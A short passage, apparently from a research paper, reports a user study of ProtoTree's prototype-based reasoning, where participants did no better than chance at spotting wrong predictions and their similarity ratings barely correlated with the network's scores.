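The ProtoTree results are the clearest sign that the primitives were a problem. Before the task, participants practised on a simple decision tree and answered 86.5% of the questions about it correctly, so most of them knew how a tree works. But when they had to find the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's reasoning, they did no better than chance at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Their ratings of how well a prototype matched a picture had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation).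 ProtoTree's paths are up to ten steps long, so their length may also have contributed to the poor results.
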